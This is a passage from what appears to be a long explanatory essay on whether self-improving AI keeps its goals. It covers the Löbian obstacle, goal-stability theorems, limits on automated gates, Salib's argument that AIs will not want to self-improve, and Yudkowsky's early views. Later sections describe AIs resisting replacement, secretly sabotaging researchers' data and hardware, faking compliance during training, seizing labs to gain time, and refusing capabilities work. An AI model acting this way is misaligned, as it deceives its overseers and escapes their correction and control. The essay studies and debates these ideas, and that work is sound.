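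- Version 0 can prove that anything proved in T₂ is true. It can therefore approve version 1, which reasons in T₂.
- Version 1 can prove the same about T₁, so it can approve version 2, which reasons in T₁.
- Version 2 can approve version 3, which reasons in T₀.
- Version 3 has no axioms about which theories to trust. It can continue to make paperclips, but it can't approve a version 4 that acts on its own proofs in T₀.

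Version 3 can never prove some things that version 0 could, such as the consistency of T₀, even if it runs a thousand times faster. An agent that starts with Tₙ gets n rewrites of this kind, so reaching version 10 would require starting with T₁₀. The designers could pick an enormous n, but they would have to pick it in advance, and the AI would still lose some mathematical strength each time it improved the rest of its design. Logicians can extend the sequence of theories beyond all the finite numbers, but any descent through it still ends after finitely many steps.

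Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered a method called parametric polymorphism, which replaces the fixed number with an unspecified one, κ. All versions can then use the same theory. Roughly, if one version proves something for κ, its parent may rely on it for κ − 1. No version knows the value of κ, so none discovers that it has reached the end. A commenter on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a post about extending the method, writes that such an agent can always tile and can prove that it can. But the guarantee still weakens by one at each step. This may be enough for a goal the AI can finish, such as filling an order for paperclips, but it is less useful for a promise never to harm anyone.

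Other constructions let each agent trust the next without any loss of logical strength, but some of these allow too much trust. For example, an AI's only goal might be that somebody eventually presses a button. Today's version proves that tomorrow's version will make sure this happens, so it leaves the button alone. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way about the next version, and nobody ever presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. A successful method has to let an agent trust its successor without letting it put off its goal forever.

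### Trust without certainty

Löb's theorem is about proof, and an agent may not need to be completely certain. In 2013 the AI researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, showed that an agent can hold consistent beliefs about its own probabilities. If P(φ) is the probability it assigns to φ, their condition, known as probabilistic reflection, is:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

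The agent can be certain that its own probability lies within any range that contains it, however narrow, but it may never know the exact value. For example, a sentence L could mean "the agent assigns L a probability below 0.5". An agent that knew its own probabilities exactly could not consistently give L any probability. If it chose a number below 0.5, it would know that L was true and should have chosen 1. If it chose 0.5 or more, it would know that L was false and should have chosen 0. Under probabilistic reflection, the agent gives L a probability of exactly 0.5. It is certain that this number lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but unsure whether it is below 0.5.

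Christiano and his colleagues proved that probabilities like these exist, but not that any computer could calculate them. Zhang and colleagues regard the method as only a partial solution to the Löbian obstacle.

Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. However, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) remark in *Understanding Trust*, he did not show that such agents can trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* sketches some results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility and use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it received any information.

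Limiting what the AI can rewrite might also avoid the problem. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about tiling research, suggests assuming that the learning algorithm has a fixed top level, under which the rest of the AI could still become very powerful. The AI would never have to approve a replacement for that level, but it also couldn't improve it.

Fallenstein and Soares thought that proof-based agents were the best available model of an agent that can't predict what its successor will do, though they did not expect real agents to base all their behaviour on formal proofs. The usual alternative in theoretical work is an agent that maximises expected utility, but they objected that such an agent has already considered every possible action in detail.

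### When a perfect maximiser keeps its goals

That alternative gives a much more reassuring answer. In 2016 Tom Everitt and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument about goal preservation into a theorem. At each step, the agent in their model chooses both an action in the world and the program that will make the next choice. For example, the factory AI might order some wire and install a new planner in the same step.

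Everitt and colleagues found that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent predicts the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. If the paperclip AI instead judged the future by whatever utility function it would have then, it could adopt one that gives every outcome the highest score and stop making paperclips. If it used its current function but planned as though its program would never change, it would see no difference between a ruinous rewrite and no rewrite, so it might ruin itself by accident.

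According to the theorem, if an agent gets both things right, restoring its original program at any later time would not change expected utility. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) give a simpler proof in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* and add, as a small correction, that the result can fail in cases with zero probability.

The theorem assumes that a modification does not directly affect the agent's utility or environment. This excludes the exceptions that Omohundro allowed, such as deleting part of a utility function to save storage. The theorem also assumes an agent that always takes the best action and so would not benefit from a better planner. The guarantee of stable goals therefore does not cover agents that make mistakes, which are the ones that would benefit from self-improvement.

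### Small mistakes that grow

Tětek and colleagues studied what happens when the agent is slightly imperfect. In their model, the agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and multiplies later utility by a discount factor γ, which is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a unit of utility counts for 0.9 if it arrives one step later and 0.81 if two steps later. The agent can expect a total of at most 1/(1 − γ), which here is 10.

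They call the agent an ε-optimiser if the expected value of its choice is within ε of the best possible. Suppose this is true when the agent starts. After it has been able to modify itself for a while, the expected loss at step t, measured from that step onwards, can be as large as:

min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹ , 1 / (1 − γ) )

Because the agent discounts future losses, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ when measured from the start. The loss measured from the start can be at most ε, so γᵗ⁻¹ × δ ≤ ε, and dividing by γᵗ⁻¹ gives the bound. The other term is the most the agent can lose.

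Suppose γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. The loss can be no more than 0.01 at step 1, but the bound rises to about 0.03 at step 11, about 1 at step 45, and 10, the whole attainable value, by step 67. Tětek and colleagues also constructed an agent that comes close to this bound. In a paperclip factory, such an agent would run a series of programs that makes paperclips perfectly for 66 steps and then stops forever. Measured from the first step, the lost production is worth less than 0.01, so the plan is within the permitted error. Measured from step 67, all the attainable value is lost. An agent that couldn't modify itself, and stayed within ε of the best choice at every step, would never lose more than 0.01.

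Tětek and colleagues worry about designers who discount the future because it makes planning easier, but who want the AI to work well in the long run. This is more likely than designers really caring so little about the future, in which case none of this would matter to them. A smaller γ makes the problem worse. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the bound takes more than 900 steps to reach its maximum.

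By contrast, the maximum loss from limited knowledge doesn't grow, however many times the agent rewrites itself. Tětek and colleagues considered an agent that always takes the best action according to its beliefs and utility function, but whose utility function differs from the correct one by up to ε in any situation. It loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 out of 10 with the same figures as before. If the error is in its predictions about the world instead, so that its probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, the bound is about 1.65. Discounting the future too heavily also causes a loss that doesn't increase over time.

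An agent with slightly wrong knowledge still chooses the best rewrites according to that knowledge, so its successors repeat its mistakes but don't add new ones. An agent that chooses imperfectly may install a successor that is worse by the agent's standards, which may then install one that is worse still. If an agent has both flaws, any error in optimisation, however small, can bring back the exponential growth.

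These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do so badly. Their agent can rewrite itself however it likes, nobody can correct it, and it doesn't reason separately about its own error rate. They leave open whether an agent that did know its error rate would be more reluctant to modify itself. How the bound grows also depends on how the agent discounts the future, so we can infer little from the exact numbers about an AI that plans differently. Even with these limits, the result shows that Everitt and colleagues' guarantee for a perfect agent doesn't extend to an almost perfect one.

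### How many rewrites can a goal survive?

Extending the earlier calculation for the paperclip AI to longer chains shows how reliable each rewrite would have to be. If each one independently keeps the goal with probability p, the chance that the goal survives n rewrites is pⁿ:

| Chance of keeping the goal at each rewrite | After 100 rewrites | After 10,000 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 0.37 | almost 0 |
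| 0.9999 | about 0.99 | about 0.37 |

For a goal to have a 99% chance of surviving a billion rewrites, the chance of losing it at each rewrite can be no more than about one in a hundred billion. Ordinary testing could not establish a failure rate that low, which is part of the appeal of formal proof.

Real rewrites probably wouldn't be independent. If the danger came from a single flaw in how the AI judges its successors, that flaw might damage the goal at the first rewrite or never, and the chance of keeping the goal would fall more slowly than the table suggests. Outside correction would also help. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of damaging the goal, and human inspectors catch and reverse 99 of every 100 damaging rewrites, the chance of keeping the goal rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 per rewrite. This assumes the inspectors can recognise damage just as well even when the AI is far more intelligent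 than they are.

The calculation also treats a goal as either intact or lost, when it might change only a little each time. In 2002, Ben Goertzel doubted that anyone could settle such questions from theory alone, but in 2020 he sketched a mathematical approach to gradual change. He imagined an AI whose goal, G, is to do something beneficial and to replace G with an improved goal, G₁, in the same spirit. G₁ also includes an instruction to replace itself in this way, so the AI produces a series of goals G, G₁, G₂ and so on. Goertzel asked whether the later goals might become more and more alike.

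The goal at the end of such a series would have to contain itself, because improving it would give the same goal back. Standard set theory forbids sets that contain themselves, but Goertzel pointed to a consistent alternative that allows them. He also suggested a way to measure how far each goal in the series is from the final one. He compared the process to drawing a Koch snowflake, which starts as a triangle and gains smaller triangles along its edges at every stage. Each stage changes the shape less than the one before, so the hundredth shape is almost the same as the ninety-ninth.

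He tentatively concluded that an AI that had already been through many improvements might keep its goals roughly the same from then on. But he knew of no reason to expect this near the start, when the goals would be closest to human ones. Small changes also don't guarantee that the goals will ever settle. If the first change has size 1 and each later change is half the size of the last, the total never exceeds 2. But if the changes have sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, even though the changes shrink towards zero. Even if the goals do settle, they may end up far from human values.

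### What an automatic check can't do

Designers could have a separate program, rather than the AI itself, accept or reject every proposed successor. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call such a program a gate. In their preprint *The Self-Improvement Problem*, they prove that if a gate must reach a decision on every possible program, it cannot both accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else.

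Suppose a program scores 1 if, on a particular input, it eventually stops and outputs 1, and scores 0 otherwise. The current program, p, scores 0, and a gate decides whether to replace it with a proposed successor, q. When q runs, it uses its own copy of the gate to find out whether the gate would accept q as a replacement for p. If the gate would accept q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement. If the gate would reject q, then q outputs 1, and the gate has turned away an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem, a result in computability theory, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

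The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as not every program gets the same score. Such a score could measure how well a successor pursues the original goal. A gate has to predict the successor's behaviour as well as inspect its code, because the code might contain an exact copy of the old utility function, which is easy to check, but never use it.

Making the gate partly random doesn't help, and hiding its code only makes it harder for someone to find a program that fools it. Moser and colleagues also explain the effect of a Gödel machine rejecting any rewrite it can't prove is an improvement. If its axioms are true, it never wrongly approves a rewrite, but it must miss infinitely many real improvements. This is because a computer could in principle list every improvement the machine can prove, but no computer could list all the real ones.

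All this applies to the worst case. Gates can still work well for restricted kinds of program, and the theorem doesn't cover gates that consult a human. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can do both jobs perfectly if it considers a limited number of candidates and judges them only by what they do within a fixed time, because it can run them all. The trick with q then fails, because q would have to run the entire gate before answering and would run out of time.

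But a time limit can hide a loss of ability. Suppose a program can solve all ten tasks in a test, but is too slow to finish any of them before the time limit. The gate gives it a score of 0, although its true score is 10. The first update makes it fast on one task and causes it to fail another, so the gate's score rises to 1 and the true score falls to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5. The gate approved every update as an improvement, yet the AI lost half its real ability, even though nobody cheated and no utility function changed. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a much longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. If the score measured how well an AI served a goal, the AI could get worse at serving that goal in the same way, even if it still had a perfect description of it.

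In the other 2026 preprint, Zhang and colleagues ask what a program needs to keep improving itself without outside help. They assume a finite program that isn't given its own source code and works out all its changes itself. They prove that such a program must contain a description of itself, and be able to use it, to make arbitrary changes to itself. They call a program's ability to simulate and evaluate its own operation "introspection", and they conjecture that a system can't sustain recursive self-modification without an architecture that supports introspection. They find no evidence that current language models have introspection in this full sense. However, people can give an AI its own code and tools for changing it, and the theorem doesn't apply in that case.

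Zhang and colleagues also prove that a program of this kind can become any other program through a series of rewrites, so no safety rule inside the code is permanently protected from change. An evaluator could reject any change to the rule, but the evaluator is also part of the code, so it can be rewritten too. This looks much like Yudkowsky's 2001 argument against relying on hard-coded prohibitions. He concluded that the AI had to want the safeguard, while Zhang and colleagues conclude that people must enforce it from outside, with something the AI cannot rewrite.

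The proof shows only which rewrites are possible. It relies on an evaluator that accepts every change, and an AI that judged its rewrites carefully might never make the harmful ones. But its judgement can't be guaranteed to be right every time, because Zhang and colleagues also show that no program can decide in every case whether a proposed successor meets a given standard of performance. Their result is much the same limit that Moser and colleagues reach.

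### The proofs are the same for paperclips

None of these arguments depends on what the AI's goal is. If G means "people flourish" instead of "there are more paperclips", the parent agent runs into Löb's theorem at the same step. A perfect maximiser keeps either goal, and the imperfect agent that Tětek and colleagues describe can lose either one at the same rate. A good way to establish trust between an AI and its successor would therefore help with both self-improvement and friendliness. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to look for one, so some people would leave the search to the AI. But the paperclip AI could use whatever it found to protect its paperclip goal.

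The theorem bounds the loss from a slightly wrong utility function, but the bound is of little use unless someone first gets the function nearly right. If the function is never wrong by more than 0.01, the loss stays small through any number of rewrites. The utility function of an AI that cares only about paperclips may be wrong by almost 1 in some situations, and the bound is then larger than the greatest possible loss. The theorem still guarantees that further rewrites won't raise the bound.

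## Would an AI that cannot align its successor refuse to improve itself?

Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to protect its goals, but an AI may want to protect them without knowing how. It might face the Löbian obstacle, or it might be a neural network whose goals neither it nor anyone else can read from its parameters. Some writers have concluded that such an AI would refuse to build a stronger successor, for much the same reasons that some people oppose building superintelligence. If they are right, the difficulty of alignment gives people some protection, because an AI with bad goals would remain roughly as capable as its makers built it.

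In this argument, a successor is aligned if it pursues what the AI wants, instead of the usual standard of what people want. A perfectly aligned successor to the paperclip AI therefore cares only about paperclips.

One version of the idea appears in a comment on *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, a LessWrong post that was online by March 2011. The commenter claimed that an intelligence explosion requires goal stability. They argued that even a paperclip maximiser has to work out how to keep its goal each time it improves, and that if this gets harder as the AI gets more intelligent, it will slow the explosion. Another reader replied that intelligence could explode even if every successor had a different goal from its parent. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether an AI that expected its successor to have a different goal would build it.

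*If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a short LessWrong post, argues that it would refuse. An AI about as intelligent as a person would know that alignment is hard, and would not improve itself unless it could guarantee that the improved version shared its goals. A misaligned AI could then improve itself rapidly only if it could solve alignment. It would also have some evidence that alignment is hard, because somebody had tried to align it and failed.

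### What odds would the AI accept?

A guarantee is more than most decisions require. Suppose the AI values staying as it is at 1. A successor that shares its goals would be worth k, and the chance of getting one is p. If the successor has other goals, the AI gets 0. It should build the successor if

p × k > 1, or equally p > 1/k

If the successor would be ten times as good at achieving the AI's goals, k is 10 and the AI should go ahead whenever p is above 0.1, even if it will probably lose everything. If k is only 1.2, p must be above about 0.83.

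Here k measures how much more the AI would get of what it wants, which may have little to do with how much more intelligent the successor is. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips would gain almost nothing from a much more intelligent successor, so it should insist on near certainty that the successor will share its goal. An AI that wants to fill the galaxy with paperclips might put k at a million and accept a one-in-a-million chance. The AIs that people have most reason to worry about therefore have the least reason to refuse to improve themselves.

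Rivals and hostile successors change the threshold. Let w be the value of staying as it is, which so far has been 1, and let h be the harm a misaligned successor would do by the AI's own standards. The AI should now improve itself if

p × k − (1 − p) × h > w, or equally p > (w + h) / (k + h)

Suppose another company's AI is about to take half the world's steel, so that w falls to 0.5. Or suppose the paperclip AI already has a stock of paperclips worth 5, and a successor with other goals would melt them down.

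| Situation | Threshold when k = 10 | Threshold when k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No rival, harmless failure (w = 1, h = 0) | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Rival (w = 0.5, h = 0) | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Hostile successor (w = 1, h = 5) | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Both (w = 0.5, h = 5) | 0.37 | 0.89 |

The AI could also use the time to work on alignment. If waiting gives it a 50% chance of learning to build a safe successor worth 10, and otherwise leaves it with 1, waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. If failure would be harmless, the AI should build the successor now only if p is above 0.55. This is a much better reason for caution than the simple comparison gives, but it applies only if the AI has time to wait.

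An AI can build a successor without being confident that its tenth descendant will share its goals. If the first successor shares them, it can weigh the same risk before building the next one, and stop if the risk is too high. But the AI does have to trust that successor to estimate the risk correctly.

### Salib's case for a pause

The fullest version of the argument is by a law professor, Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, which began as a working paper in May 2023. He found only one earlier academic paper on the question, by the economist Joshua Gans, who assumed that an AI could improve itself only by building narrow systems specialised in gaining power, and that it could not solve alignment. Salib wanted an argument that didn't need those assumptions. It has three premises:

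1. An AI that can improve itself has reason to fear more capable systems, including any it creates.
2. AIs that recognise this danger are more likely to emerge than AIs that don't, or that have already solved alignment.
3. AIs that want to avoid self-improvement could resist it collectively, even if competition pushed them towards it.

He concludes that self-improvement is "somewhat unlikely" even once it becomes possible. When he writes that an AI fears something, he means only that it will act as if it does.

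Salib supports the first premise with the standard argument that powerful AI endangers people, which combines the orthogonality thesis with the claims that alignment is hard and that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek resources and preserve itself. This argument doesn't depend on who built the AI. He imagines a paperclip AI, AI1, that builds a stronger AI, AI2, to collect steel. AI2 starts to dismantle the hardware that AI1 runs on, and by then AI1 is too weak to stop it.

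AI1 could instead give AI2 its own objective function, the formula that scored AI1's performance in training. But if the formula counts only the paperclips each AI makes itself, AI1 has created a stronger competitor. The two could share a single copy of the formula, so they always get the same score. Salib thinks even this would fail, because AI1 may not care about the formula. Training rewarded AI1 for making paperclips, but it may have learned to value bending metal into that shape. AI2, trained with the same formula, might discover that casting paperclips is more efficient and come to value casting. That would be a disaster by AI1's values, even though people who wanted paperclips would consider AI2 an improvement.

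Salib supports this with an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual world. Each chest required a key, and the training levels always had more chests than keys. The researchers then moved the AI to a level with twice as many keys as chests. It collected every key before it opened the last chest, although spare keys earned no reward. It had apparently learned to value keys as well as chests, an example of what researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Salib expects this to be the usual result for highly capable systems, partly because many different goals earn the same reward in training, and partly because concrete goals are easier to plan for than abstract ones.

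The experiment is a good reason to doubt that a newly trained successor will have exactly the goals its builder wanted. But it doesn't establish whether p is 0.9 or 0.05, and an AI that expects a large gain would go ahead at one of those values and wait at the other.

### Which ability comes first?

Salib's second premise is about the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a stronger system. He first judges how dangerous each of the six possible orders would be for people.

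| Order | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises the risk first | Waits until it can both improve itself and align the result | Low |
| Self-improvement, then risk, then alignment | Improves for a while, then stops until it has solved alignment | Moderate |
| Self-improvement, then alignment, then risk | Improves as far as it can without a pause | High |
| It solves alignment first | Improves as far as it can without a pause | High |

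Salib expects AIs to recognise the risk of self-improvement before they can improve themselves or align the result, because he expects the easiest ability to come first. To recognise the risk, an AI must know that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. Salib thinks deliberate self-improvement requires this knowledge too, along with expertise in machine learning. He considers alignment harder still, because few of the possible capable AIs are aligned, and researchers will probably find many ways to build unaligned ones first. He adds that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

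AIs will therefore most likely become able to recognize the risk first, then to improve themselves, and then to align the improved systems. Salib predicts that when AI reaches roughly the level of an average person, progress will level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way". People and AIs would then be working on similarly difficult alignment problems with similar abilities, and people might solve theirs first. The qualification makes the prediction hard to test, because continued progress alone wouldn't show whether the AIs saw no danger in it or had no influence over it.

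Salib also argues that the dangerous orders are less alarming than they look. AIs would be likely to solve alignment before they learned to improve themselves only if alignment were easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they would probably solve alignment soon too. This is reassuring only if giving an AI human goals is about as hard for people as passing on its own goals is for an AI. If the AI's problem is much easier, it might solve it while people are still stuck on theirs, and it would then have no reason to wait.

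### Faster chips, extra copies and small steps

An AI can become more powerful without training a new mind. It could run on faster hardware, which would leave its goals as they are, or make a million copies of itself. Salib accepts that better hardware is a fairly safe kind of improvement, but he thinks an AI might need to do something like build a chip factory to get it, which would give people a chance to notice. He also cites Bostrom's point that a simulated human brain running at enormous speed would behave very differently from the original person, if only because everything around it would seem slow. Similarly, a much faster AI might develop new priorities.

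The point about factories is weak, since an AI with money could rent computing power. Bostrom's point is stronger, but it applies to very large increases in speed.

As for copies, Salib notes that large groups, such as corporations and governments, often behave in ways their members don't want. Copies might also compete. If AI1 wants to maximise the metal that AI1 itself bends, an exact copy that wants to maximise its own bending is a rival. He expects such self-centred goals to be common, because training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself. A commenter on Salib's 2023 summary of the paper suggested that the AI could delete each copy after a short time or a single task, and forbid copies of copies. This wouldn't be completely safe, but an AI that feared competitors or expected people to shut it down might accept the risk, at least while it looked for a permanent solution to alignment.

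Another commenter pointed out that people already improve themselves with stimulants, meditation and deliberate practice, and rarely fear becoming someone else. He said that if he were a mind running on silicon, he would happily accept a faster processor or a built-in search engine. After a few safe upgrades, he thought, he might be intelligent enough to prove that a deeper change was safe too. Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk. But he doubted that the safest ones would transform an AI's capabilities, and said his argument concerns changes that could plausibly alter its goals in unplanned ways.

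Small gains can add up, however. Suppose each step multiplies what the AI can achieve by 1.2 and has a 99% chance of preserving its goals, well above the threshold of 83%. After ten steps the AI would be about 6.2 times as effective, with a 90% chance that its goals had survived, so the series would be worth about 5.6 to it, compared with 1 for not changing. An AI that would refuse one enormous leap might therefore take many small steps. Salib's argument gives it a reason to refuse only if, at some stage, every useful step is also risky.

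Salib argued that keeping backups wouldn't let an AI undo a change to its goals, because the changed version would want to keep its new goals and so wouldn't restore the old version. The AI might be able to detect the change just before it happened, but he thought this would probably require it to understand its own parameters. The original could also keep running and retain control of the backup, but it would then have to control a stronger system, which is the same problem people face with AI. That may be manageable if the new system is only slightly stronger.

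### Whose goals are easier to pass on?

Salib thinks aligning a successor is about as hard for an AI as aligning an AI is for people. The AI can read the formula people used to train it, but the goals it actually acquired are spread across billions of parameters. To copy those goals into a different system, it would first have to find them, and so solve one of the main problems human researchers face.

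But an AI can preserve goals that it doesn't understand. An exact copy of its parameters keeps all its goals, so the AI only has to avoid damaging them when it makes changes, whereas people first have to get human values into a machine. This advantage is limited, because an AI that doesn't know which parameters encode its goals can't be sure which ones are safe to change. Still, it can make a small change, compare the new version's behaviour with its own in thousands of situations, and discard the new version if the behaviour looks wrong.

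A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, an essay by David Manheim, argues that the first AI to match the best human researchers will have the program that created it, which will then be the best known method for making such a researcher. Running a slightly different version of that program may produce a successor similar to itself. He guesses that the AI could fairly easily become much more capable while keeping its values close enough to satisfy it, and that a lead of a few months over its rivals might let it remain careful and still win. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* likewise suggests that an AI might begin with a successor that is only slightly more capable and that it can still trust.

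Goal misgeneralisation counts somewhat against this, because similar training can produce different goals, as with the bender and the caster. Salib's examples don't show how often this happens between one highly capable AI and a slightly better one, and nobody has measured it. His claim that the two problems are equally hard is most convincing when the AI must train a very different successor from scratch, and least convincing when it can modify a copy of itself and test the copy. I therefore expect an AI's task to be easier than ours for the first few steps.

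Some of that last advantage depends on what the AI wants. An AI that cares only about paperclips can accept being replaced by something that makes more of them, but one that cares about its own existence has a reason to object even to a successor with identical goals.

### AIs that never consider the question

In *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, a LessWrong discussion started by KvmanThinking in 2025, one participant describes an ordinary AI agent, a language model that uses software tools in a loop until it finishes a task. If someone asks it to make code for a graphics chip run faster, it will rearrange operations and test that the output is still correct. It is very unlikely to consider whether the code will help train a rival AI, or to sabotage the code if so. It could therefore contribute to a successor without taking the successor's goals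 into account.

KvmanThinking objected that an AI with any goal will want its successor to pursue that goal. Others asked why we should assume that real systems have such stable goals. One suggested that repeated self-modification may eventually produce an AI that protects its goals, but could start with something much less coherent, such as a language model or a person.

Salib partly concedes the point. He says people might use narrow systems with no awareness of their own goals to improve AI, and that this would be a serious danger. But he doesn't count it as self-improvement, because he is answering the older argument about rational agents that improve themselves to achieve their goals. That is a fair reply to Omohundro, but it leaves out a lot of what might happen. Salib also notes that GPT-4 could readily explain why a stronger AI might threaten a weaker one. But being able to explain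 the risk doesn't mean an AI will act on it, just as a student can explain an ethical theory without living by it.

An AI that considers the question might still be too optimistic. A commenter on Manheim's essay points out that training favours beliefs that make an AI a productive researcher, including the belief that its current alignment methods will probably work. If many AIs face the same choice, the least cautious one decides the outcome. If 100 AIs each independently have a 1% chance of wrongly judging a successor safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 63%.

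Or the AI might not regard its present goals as final. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that reflects on its conflicting drives and decides it would rather have other goals. Similarly, a person may take up a religion or a course of study knowing it could change what they care about, and be glad afterwards that it did. Such an AI would assign some value to a successor with different goals, rather than the 0 used in the decision example, and so would be more willing to build one.

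### When other people hold the switch

An AI's reluctance to improve itself matters only if developers need its consent. Companies already use existing models to help build new ones, and a company that wants a better model can train one itself. Salib admits that people could lose the benefit of a pause by pushing AI past the human level without help from self-improving systems.

Salib suggests that the AIs might try to prevent this. They could corrupt researchers' data, put bugs in their code, damage their hardware, or produce false results that lead to dead ends. They would have an extra motive, since companies stop running old models when better ones arrive. He thinks the sabotage might save people from creating a superintelligence. But an AI that secretly sabotages its makers' work is already out of their control, so it would be odd to rely on that sabotage for safety.

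Manheim would prefer open refusal. He wrote his essay largely for near-future AI systems, to persuade them not to help build more capable ones until someone has solved alignment. He points out that each model is helping to build its own replacement, which may share neither its goals nor those of the people in charge. He also acknowledges that refusal may not work, because a company can keep trying until a model cooperates, or punish the ones that refuse. When a commenter asked whether training could remove the refusals, another replied that it might not be easy, because a model that can tell training from real work could learn to comply only in training.

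Suppose the AI can neither refuse nor sabotage effectively, and expects its makers to switch it off next year and install something with unknown goals. Staying as it is may then be worth only 0.05. If k is 10 and failure does no harm, it should help to build the successor if p is above 0.005. Its best option may be to do the work and quietly try to pass on its own goals.

### People know the argument and build anyway

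Companies continue to develop more capable AI although many of their leaders say it could be catastrophic. Each can argue that if it stops, a competitor will continue, and an AI might improve itself for the same reason.

Salib answers with his third premise. He allows that building AI may be what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which everyone would willingly hold back if they were sure everyone else would too. AIs might be able to give each other that assurance by revealing their code. An AI could also use its own intentions to predict what an exact copy of itself would do. Few AIs would need to coordinate at first, and the first one able to improve itself would have no others to coordinate with. By contrast, dozens of laboratories around the world can make advances in AI.

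The suggestion about code is in tension with the rest of his case. If one AI can read another's intentions in its code, it should be able to read its successor's too, which would make building one much less risky for it. Salib acknowledges in a footnote that reading the code might be hard. His points about exact copies and small numbers don't have this difficulty, though the number of systems won't stay small if people keep building new ones.

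Some commenters on Manheim's essay had taken part in tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments, companies and AIs. In one, all the AIs were misaligned and refused to improve themselves rapidly because they didn't think they could control the result. In another, the American AI refused to work on capabilities until people it trusted were in power, but it was willing to sabotage China's progress. These exercises show that the argument occurs naturally to people who imagine themselves as an AI, but they are poor evidence of what a real AI would do.

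One commenter thought AIs would race each other as humans do, with each expecting another company's AI to go ahead if it refused. Another replied that people disagree about whether the danger is real, and that more capable AIs should be better at settling this. Better judgment would help if a successor is too dangerous to build, but if p is 0.3 and k is 10, an AI that reasons more clearly will build one sooner.

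### Taking power first

KvmanThinking proposed a more worrying way for an AI to avoid the dilemma. To improve itself without changing its values, an AI would need to understand a great deal about minds, including its own. An AI with that understanding might already be able to take over the world without improving itself first. One participant agreed and compared this to Sable, a fictional AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that becomes dangerous before it has solved its own alignment problem. But he didn't think this made people safer, because companies will have AIs work on self-improvement as soon as they can.

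Salib thinks an AI could be dangerous without improving itself. He says that AIs well short of superintelligence could deceive people, break into computer systems or control weapons, perhaps causing harm on the scale of a pandemic or nuclear war. He wants regulators to pay more attention to these risks.

His argument may even give a capable AI a reason to seize power early. An AI that fears a misaligned successor needs time to work on alignment, and rivals and impatient makers could cut that time short. If it controlled the laboratories and the chip factories, it could stop anyone else from building a stronger AI and then take as long as it liked.

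## Does greater intelligence bring good values with it?

An AI with bad goals would be much less dangerous if greater intelligence tended to correct them. People could then concentrate on making AI improve itself and expect friendliness to follow. Some writers expect this because they think a superintelligence would discover what is morally right. Others argue that an AI able to redesign itself could hardly misunderstand what its makers wanted, or that useful work already consists largely of doing what people want.

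### The argument Yudkowsky gave up

Before he worked on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky believed that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), one of his posts about his own mistakes, reconstructs the argument he had used in 1997. If life has no meaning, every outcome has a utility of zero, so people should act as if it has one. Humans have never agreed on what that meaning is, so they need a superintelligence to find out. If the superintelligence then wiped out humanity, that would be the right thing to do, unless nothing was right.

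Let q be the probability that life has a meaning. The value of building the superintelligence is then

q × (its value if life has a meaning) + (1 − q) × 0

The second term is always zero, so the argument never has to consider what the AI would do in that case.

Yudkowsky later saw that he had confused what is right with what a purely logical argument could compel any mind to do. People would object to being killed even if no argument could persuade every possible mind to spare them. Suppose the probability q that some morality binds all minds is 0.5, and a superintelligence would be worth 10 if there is such a morality. If there isn't, the AI pursues something arbitrary, which people would value at −100. The 1997 calculation counts that outcome as 0, so it gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and favours building the AI. Counting what people want gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, which favours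 not building it.

Yudkowsky changed his mind slowly. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he says it occurred to him in 2000 that some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. One was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky felt he owed it to Atkins to take the problem seriously. He began working out how programmers could give an AI a fallback morality, which forced him to think about morality as something to put into code. In the 2008 essay, he considers that change in thinking more important than his reasons for starting.

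Yudkowsky explains in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008) that even the 2001 design was at first only a contingency plan. In 2002 he still thought the 1997 plan might have worked. He abandoned it while writing a science fiction story about a device that had no mind but could force particular outcomes. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he noticed that the device steers the future into a narrow range of possibilities, as natural selection and human intelligence do. An AI does this by predicting the results of its actions and ranking them with a utility function. With a different function, the same machinery would steer the future somewhere else. He concluded that his old design would have killed everyone and turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

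His later picture does not rule out moral truths. It explains how a machine could be very powerful without following any.

### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

For moral truths to make a superintelligence friendly, five things have to be true:

1. Moral truths exist.
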